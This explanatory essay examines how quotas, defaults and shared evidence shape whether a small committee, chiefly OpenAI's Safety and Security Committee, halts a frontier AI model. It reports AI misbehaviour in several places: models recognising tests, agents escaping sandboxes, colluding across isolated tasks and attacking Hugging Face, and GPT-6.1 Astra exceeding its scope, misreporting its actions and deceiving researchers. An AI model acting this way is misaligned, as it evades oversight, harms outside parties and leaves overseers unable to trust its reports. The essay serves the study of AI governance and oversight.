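# How membership and voting rules affect whether a small committee halts a frontier AI model

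## The decision to halt a model, and the arithmetic of a vote

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models and test each one for signs of misalignment, which means pursuing goals or using methods that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. Sometimes the companies find something worrying, and someone has to decide whether to continue. At a few developers, a small group, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, holds part of the power to decide. The group's decision depends on the model, but also on who its members are and how many of them have to agree.

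Nobody has run an experiment on how different committees would vote on a dangerous AI model, so the evidence has to come from probability theory and from groups that face similar choices, such as juries, panels that advise drug regulators and the boards that stop clinical trials. The theory is the easiest place to start.

### What a developer can halt

A halt is a decision to stop or delay the training, the internal use or the release of a model.

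Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, intervened at the earlier stage, postponing the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

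Developers usually start using a model internally well before they release it, and they can give it access to their own tools and systems. A halt on internal use may cover all staff or only one purpose. For instance, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Release is the last point at which a developer can hold a model back from the public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

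A committee that controls only a model's release cannot stop harm that happens during testing. Gangwar notes that models have already broken out of test environments and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why the evidence leaves room for judgement

For some dangers, good tests nearly make a vote unnecessary. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Somebody still had to judge whether the model had reached that level, and OpenAI described its early evidence as preliminary.

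Misalignment is harder to reduce to a threshold, because a clean test result has several possible explanations: the model is safe, the test missed the problem, or the model recognised the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will appear only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand. The technology news site The Decoder described a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers found signs that models could detect when they were being tested, which casts doubt on both good and bad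 results.

A bad test result can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI called off the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports the company's explanation that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its task. These are differences of degree, with no set threshold beyond which release is wrong.

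So the decision falls to people, usually only a few, because most of the evidence is inside the company, much of it is confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise. Some decisions also have to be made fast. Jackson objects that a private company should not be making this choice, and governments do sometimes step in. In June 2026, for example, the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend use of two models, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Where no government acts, much depends on whether developers are willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

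### Two errors, a quota and a default

A committee can err by letting a dangerous model go ahead (a missed halt) or by stopping one that was safe enough (a false halt). People learn more from experience about missed halts, because a released model may do visible damage, while a halted model is seldom used enough for anyone to find out that it was harmless.

False halts do harm too. ABC News reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The harm from a missed halt depends on the model and on what the developer failed to halt. Letting a risky training run continue in a sealed environment is a smaller mistake than releasing the finished model to millions of people, so the same committee might reasonably want different voting rules for the two decisions.

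The two features of a voting rule that matter most here are the quota, which is the number of votes needed to halt, and the default, which is what happens if the committee does not reach its quota or does not vote. People tend to argue about the quota and forget the default, though the default can largely determine the outcome. OpenAI's rule for its automated monitoring defaults to a halt. When the system raises its most serious alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The company's second training pause of 2026 had a similar default, since OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

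A rule that makes a halt more likely is not necessarily a better rule. A committee that halted every model would never miss a dangerous one, but it would be ignoring the evidence. A sound decision uses the information members hold and fits the stated harms of a missed halt and a false halt. It can still turn out to be wrong, and a committee can also halt a dangerous model by luck, for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

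### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a result on how often a majority gets a two-way question right. The modern statement, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), rests on two assumptions:

- Competence: each member has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Independence: one member's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right.

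If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely that side is to come up most often. If each member is right 70% of the time (p = 70%), a majority is right 78.4% of the time in a group of three, 83.7% in a group of five and 90.1% in a group of nine. If p is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

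The calculation also assumes sincere voting, meaning that each member votes for the answer they think is correct. Members sometimes vote strategically, choosing a vote based on what it would do if it decided the outcome, and the simple arithmetic then no longer applies. The calculation further assumes that there is a correct answer. "Is this model dangerous?" has one only if the committee has agreed on what counts as dangerous; otherwise, members may be voting on different questions.

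Real members are not equally competent, and adding weaker members can make a committee less accurate than its best member alone. If two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time join a member who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Committees with the same average competence can also differ in accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024) works through a case that goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, in which two members are never wrong and a third is right 10% of the time. Their average is 70%, but their majority is always right. Three members who are each right 70% of the time have the same average, and their majority is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

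### Five members, five possible quotas

This example uses a committee of five whose members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Members vote to halt a model they think is dangerous, and the model goes ahead unless the votes to halt reach the quota. For a dangerous model, the chance of exactly three votes to halt is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, because there are ten ways to pick the three members who get it right. Adding the chances of four votes (36.0%) and five (16.8%) gives an 83.7% chance of a halt when the quota is three. The other figures are calculated the same way.

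| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous model halted | Safe model halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.2% |

The results vary widely, even though the members and their evidence are the same in every row. Under a unanimity rule, this fairly competent committee lets five out of six dangerous models through. If any one member can halt a model, the committee stops nearly all the dangerous models and most of the safe ones.

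Changing the quota reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the committee needs better information or members who judge it better. If each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and the quota stays at three, the committee halts 94.2% of dangerous models and 5.8% of safe ones.

If one of the five members is recused because of a financial or professional conflict of interest and the quota stays at three, the chance that the committee halts a dangerous model falls from 83.7% to 65.2%. The absence has the same effect as a vote for the default, which here is not to halt. Suppose the default is reversed, so that the model stays halted unless four members vote to release it. With all five voting, this is the same rule as a quota of two votes to halt. With only four voting, release requires a unanimous vote, and the share of safe models halted rises from 47.2% to 76.0%.

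### What the costs imply for the quota

The best row of the table for a committee depends on how likely it thinks a model is to be unsafe and how bad it considers each kind of error. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimises the chance of error when the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. Minimising the chance of error treats both errors as equally bad. A committee deciding on a halt will often think that most models are safe, which favours requiring more votes to halt, and that a missed halt is much worse than a false one, which favours requiring fewer.

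The rule that balances them is short. Halt if

Given the votes, halting the model has the lower expected loss when the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the loss from a missed halt, is greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the loss from a false halt.

If a missed halt is r times as bad as a false one, halting minimizes expected loss whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, when r is 20, and 10% when r is 9.

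A committee can convert its votes into a probability that a model is dangerous. If 20% of the models that reach the committee are dangerous, the odds of danger are 1 to 4 before anyone votes. A member with 70% accuracy is 7/3 times as likely to raise an alarm over a dangerous model as over a safe one, so each alarm multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each all-clear multiplies them by 3/7. Two alarms and three all-clears therefore have the same effect as one all-clear, and the odds become 1/4 × 3/7 = 3/28, a probability of 9.7%. Three alarms and two all-clears have the same effect as one alarm, and the odds become 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, a probability of 36.8%.

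| Alarms among five members | Probability the model is dangerous | Halting is worthwhile if a missed halt costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 277 false halts |
| 1 | 1.9% | 51 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 36.8% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 94.5% | 0.06 |

If failing to halt a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as a false halt, two votes of five should be enough to halt. A model with two votes against it is probably safe, but its 9.7% chance of being dangerous is about twice the threshold for halting. If the ratio is nine to one, the threshold is 10%, so the committee should wait for a third vote. The choice is close at that ratio. Counting each false halt as one unit, the company's loss per hundred models is about 42 with a quota of three and 43 with a quota of two. At twenty to one, the loss is 78 with a quota of three, 50 with a quota of two, and 333 if halting requires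 a unanimous vote.

The answer depends on the assumed inputs. If only 5% of models are dangerous, two alarms leave the probability of danger at 2.2%, and the committee should require three votes to halt even if releasing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as halting a safe one. The relevant share is among the models the committee reviews. If staff refer only the cases that trouble them, that share could be far higher than among all models, which would favor a lower quota.

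I suggest that designers of such a committee worry most about the assumption that members are equally good at recognising danger and safety.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can be right most of the time overall and still be wrong most of the time about one kind of case. Models that can recognise a test would produce this pattern. Suppose each member spots only 40% of dangerous models but clears 90% of safe ones. If one model in five is dangerous, each member is right 80% of the time, a better record than before. Yet a majority of five now halts only 31.7% of dangerous models, and a majority of nine only 26.7%. Such members rarely raise an alarm, so an alarm is informative. If missing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as halting a safe one, a single alarm from a committee of five puts the probability of danger at 16.5%, far above the threshold for halting,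 and the best quota drops to one.

### When members share their evidence

All of these figures assume that members vote independently. Members of a committee inside a company are unlikely to do so, because they probably read the same summary of the test results, written by the same staff.

In the extreme case, all five members rely on one briefing that is right 70% of the time, and all follow it when they vote. Every vote is then unanimous, so whatever the quota, the committee halts 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, just as a single member would.

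The committee may also badly misread its own unanimity. Five independent all-clears would lower the probability of danger from 20% to 0.4%, but five based on the same briefing count as only one and lower it to 9.7%. If wrongly proceeding is twenty times as bad as wrongly halting, that is still above the 4.8% threshold for halting, so the sound decision is to halt even after a unanimous vote to proceed.

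Even partial dependence between members can remove most of the accuracy a committee gains by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which each member copies an opinion leader's judgement with some probability. If four members each copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, and everyone's own judgement is right 70% of the time, the majority of the five is right 73.0% of the time. That compares with 83.7% when all five judge independently and 70% for the leader alone.

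A different voting procedure can remove some of this dependence. In sequential voting, members hear the earlier votes and may herd, meaning that they vote with earlier voters against their own assessment. Simultaneous voting prevents this because everyone votes before seeing any other vote. But even in a secret simultaneous vote, members still rely on shared evidence, so a briefing that misleads one of them probably misleads the others.

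Adding members does not fix this either. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in one case out of six. Members read it independently, and are right 80% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads, so each is again right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 79.5% of the time, and even a very large committee cannot exceed 83.3%, the share of cases in which the evidence is sound. Five members with independent evidence did slightly better than that. Dietrich (2008) argues that the problem is general, and that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions, competence and independence, together. Treating the shared evidence as known may make the votes independent, but the members are then no longer competent in the cases where it misleads.

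Discussion pools what members know, but it also makes their votes more alike. It can still improve the decision if members arrived with different information, because each vote then rests on more of it. If they all arrived with the same briefing, they have little to pool. Three members with separate sources, each right 70% of the time, are right 78.4% of the time by majority vote, while fifty members who follow one briefing of the same quality are right 70% of the time.

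## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors who can stop the company from releasing a model. They sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Their names and main powers are public, but the agreements and announcements that define the committee do not state how many votes a halt requires, so outsiders can only guess how often it would let a dangerous model through.

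### Two earlier checks

OpenAI had two other checks on its decisions before the committee existed. Both failed, and a different voting rule probably would not have prevented this.

One was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with its largest investor, Microsoft, to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times reported it in June 2024, then confirmed it. No quota could have prevented the test, because nobody had asked the board to vote.

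The other check was the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, explained why in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, but that he had not tried to deceive the board.

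Altman's removal lasted less than a week. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and McCauley resigned. The directors had enough votes to remove him but lacked the support of the people the decision would have affected. A committee that halts a model also needs the support of staff and management, though it asks much less of them. Adam D'Angelo, who also voted to remove Altman, kept his seat on the board and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

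### From recommendations to an approval right

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. OpenAI (2024) named nine founding members. Four were directors: D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, the board's chair Bret Taylor, and Altman. The other five were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment research. Counting Altman, six of the nine worked for the company they were supervising, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that some observers expected little independent oversight from a panel of insiders.

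Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. OpenAI noted at the time that Altman and the company's technical staff were still members. Kolter was then the only AI researcher on the board, according to The Bradford Era (2024).

In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Kolter became chair, and the other three members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also gave the committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the four members could delay a model that the other directors wanted to release.

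The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, then had a chance to strengthen the arrangement. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public mission but can still make money for shareholders. The attorneys general could have objected, but in October 2025 they agreed not to in return for commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

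Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

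Kolter told the Associated Press that most of this confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements still matter because OpenAI can no longer quietly take those powers away.

### What the committee can halt

The committee can delay a release, require safety measures before it, or halt it. It can do so even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so members do not have to prove that the model exceeds them, which matters most for misalignment.

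It is less clear whether the committee can halt training or internal use. The agreements explicitly mention only halting releases. The approval right may reach further, because the committee oversees safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them. A contract between the Foundation and the company should settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. California's attorney general was due to receive a copy.

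Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, asks OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording and the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Until OpenAI does, outsiders cannot tell whether a training run needs the committee's approval.

### The unpublished voting rule

The two agreements and OpenAI's announcements about the committee do not state how many votes the committee needs, how many members must attend, or when a member must withdraw over a conflict of interest. The company promised California that it would have conflict-of-interest policies, but according to Not For Private Gain, it has not disclosed their details.

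*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, was published before the committee existed. It divides the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether decisions are binding) and resources. It sets out options without recommending a single design. OpenAI has since disclosed a good deal about its committee's responsibilities, legal structure and members, but almost nothing about how it votes or what resources it has.

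Under Delaware law, which governs the Foundation, a committee can meet if a majority of its members attend, and a majority of those present decides, unless the corporation's own documents provide otherwise. If OpenAI follows this rule, three members of a five-person committee could hold a meeting, and two of them could decide whether to release a model.

The default when the committee has no majority could matter even more. From September 2024 to September 2026 the committee had four members, so it could split two against two. A tie would stop a release that needs the committee's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it. OpenAI's agreements contain both an approval right and a power to halt, and it is not obvious which would govern a tied vote.

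Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. If three of the four must vote to halt, the committee stops 65.2% of dangerous models and 8.4% of safe ones. If three of the four must vote to approve, it stops 91.6% of dangerous models and 34.8% of safe ones. With five members voting, the two rules give the same result, because either three vote to halt or three vote to approve. The difference returns whenever one of the five is absent or recused.

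### The members

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026. If the four members of 2025 all stayed on, it now has five.

| Member | Background | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety and robustness of AI | Observer, no vote |
| Paul Christiano | Former head of alignment research at OpenAI, now a US government adviser | Observer, no vote |
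| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer at the company.

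His arrival raised the number of AI researchers on the committee from one to two. Nakasone's background is valuable when the danger is a cyberattack, but judging whether a model is misaligned takes different knowledge, and before September 2026 Kolter was the only member who had made a career of studying how AI models fail. The other three would have had to rely heavily on him or on OpenAI's staff, which is close to the case in which members copy an opinion leader. With a second specialist, the committee has at least one member qualified to disagree with the chair.

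In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while stressing that the figures were subjective. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His estimates don't concern any particular model, but a member who holds these views is likely to need less evidence before voting to halt one.

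He previously worked at OpenAI and, until 2024, belonged to the body that oversees Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). He also founded the research centre from which METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, later split off. He has promised to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and model evaluations in his government job, but that promise does not cover his votes on the committee.

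If the committee decides by majority, the three members who are also company directors can outvote the two specialists, Kolter and Christiano, who would need one more vote to stop a model. If any single member could block a release, either specialist could do so alone, and the overlap between the boards would matter far less.

D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements. A long halt could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, which would give him a financial interest in the vote. Whether he would have to withdraw depends on the recusal rule.

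### Two formal delays and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said its requests for information before the final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

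So the committee has used at least its power to delay, but it is hard to judge how well. Formal delays were evidently rare, which could mean that the committee was lenient, or that it was strict but staff brought it only well-prepared models. The public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, and so cannot tell whether the delays prevented any harm or held back models that were already safe enough. The lack of resistance is reassuring, but it also means that the committee's authority has not yet faced a serious test in public.

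The informal delays may matter more, because they seem to need no vote. If one member can hold up a review by asking for more data, any member can impose a short delay alone. Letting one member halt a model permanently would do a lot of harm, because it would stop most safe models too. It is much easier to defend a rule that lets any member ask questions, since a false alarm delays the review only until they are answered.

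GPT-6 Astra was probably the most difficult release to come before the committee so far. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient.

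The company's evidence on misalignment included a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but a model that recognised that it was being tested would also have scored zero.

OpenAI did not mention the committee in *Path to Astra*, and it released the model within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It therefore presumably cleared Astra, or at least chose not to stop it. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement whether the members voted or how they split. Christiano joined after the release, so the decision fell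 to the four-member committee.

One of Astra's safeguards is that OpenAI monitors the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers were worried about how well this reasoning could be monitored. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak had worked on finding out why it had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. If staff already knew about this problem in early September, the committee needed to know about it too.

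### What a part-time committee can see

The delays Kolter described all concerned releases. OpenAI's most serious safety failure of 2026 happened during testing, before there was a release to approve.

Not For Private Gain gives a chronology of the Hugging Face breach, drawing on accounts by OpenAI and others. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

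Staff had at least two clear chances to halt the evaluation, on 27 June and before they resumed it on 7 July. Whether the committee knew about either decision is not public. Its explicit power to halt a release would not have applied to an evaluation. Its right to approve actions related to safety and security might have applied, if restarting a risky evaluation counts as such an action. That again depends on the unpublished contract.

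Even with full authority, five part-time directors could hardly have made these decisions themselves, because the warning signs were technical and scattered across teams, and there were only days to act. More realistically, the committee could have set a rule in advance, such as requiring staff to stop any evaluation in which an agent reached the internet without permission and to get a named person's approval before restarting it. That would have made a halt the default without the directors having to review server logs.

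The breach also shows a limit of the voting calculations, which cover only the cases a committee hears about. With a quota of three, the five-member committee from the earlier example stops 83.7% of the dangerous cases it reviews, but only 41.8% of all dangerous cases if staff refer just half of them. Lowering the quota to two votes raises the overall share to 48.5%, while keeping it at three and getting staff to refer three-quarters of the cases raises it to 62.8%. When many problems go unreported, better reporting can therefore stop more dangerous cases than a lower quota, without raising the rate of false halts among the safe models under review.

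The committee's members currently get most of their information from the people they supervise. Company leaders brief them on safety evaluations, and the chair sees what the company's directors see. Neither arrangement helps them find a problem that management has missed. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved in the breach, so even a committee with complete access to their alerts would have seen nothing. After the breach, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

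Employees could alert the committee directly if they feel safe doing so. Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to it in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. They denied leaking to the press or knowingly breaking company rules, and warned that how OpenAI handled the dismissals was making other staff afraid to raise concerns. This is their side of the dispute. But fear would harm the committee's work even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because staff who cannot tell what is allowed may keep quiet.

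The committee could also get information from outside experts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot could still help the committee a great deal if the assessors can report to its members without going through management.

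### Staff, overlapping boards and OpenAI's reply

Critics of the committee mostly accept that its formal powers are substantial, but doubt that it has the means or enough independence to use them.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company, although it has hired people to run its grant programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. A committee that relies on the company's analysis cannot easily check it, although most of the expertise and all of the models are in the company. The company's own capacity to assess risks is also in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness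 team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

The California agreement offers a partial remedy. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides, so the board can act if its committee is short of staff.

Critics also object to that board. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company. OpenAI had promised to name a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays is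 evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but it does not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a model that the company badly wanted to release.

OpenAI has defended its structure in general terms, describing it at the time of the restructuring as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said that its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI can also point to the legal duty to put the mission first in safety decisions, and to the annual training on that duty for directors who serve on both boards. None of this answers the complaint about staff. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

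Committee members who also sit on the company's board hear about its plans early and can raise concerns before a launch date is set, which is a reasonable argument for some overlap. But Kolter and Christiano get much of the same information as observers, without owing the company a director's duties, so the committee could probably keep most of the benefit with less overlap.

Even if the Foundation and the company shared no directors, the Foundation would still have a financial interest in the company. CalMatters put its stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's charitable work depends on that money, so a halt that lowered the company's value would leave it with less to give away, even if no committee member personally lost money.

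## The halts of 2026 and who decided them

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four large halts between August and November 2026. The public knows roughly what stopped each time and why, but much less about who decided. No committee vote on any of the four is publicly known.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Who spoke for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; no end date for the largest run | The company, naming nobody |
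| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | The company, naming nobody |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for releases | Dario Amodei, chief executive |

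### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again through a narrower, more secure route, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate measure.

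Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, Fortune reported. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

The August halt was a large number of separate decisions, because each job stayed off by default until somebody cleared it. OpenAI did not disclose who cleared the jobs. As with the evaluations behind the breach, a small committee could at most have set the conditions for restarting.

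Anthropic seemed confident at the time that it would not need to do the same. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its own training. This suggests that a developer's confidence that it will not need to halt is a poor guide to whether it will.

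OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The training pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI published its detailed account on 23 October. By then it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

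OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and, before restarting, had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

The second pause also casts some doubt on how the first one ended. In August OpenAI described new network controls meant to stop a single compromised job from reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, a model got out through a configuration error. OpenAI was still putting the controls in place, so the error may have been in a part of the system they did not yet cover. Even so, a decision to restart can be a missed halt, just as a decision not to stop can. If a committee votes only on stopping, whoever is running the project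 decides when to restart.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the clearest case so far of a developer stopping a release over misalignment, because the stated problem was how the model behaved, while the earlier pauses were partly about security.

OpenAI had intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain explained that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one evaluation concerned whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the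 other how it reported its actions. Gangwar adds, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI did not publicly define the terms, so outside researchers had to interpret them. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected several responses. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford took "scope" to mean that a goal does not entitle a model to take every action that would help achieve it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, took accurate reporting to include telling the user about actions the model could not complete.

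The two faults are worse together. If a model exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can notice and perhaps undo the damage. If it also misreports its actions, the user loses that chance, and the more work the model does alone, the less likely anyone is to catch the problem another way.

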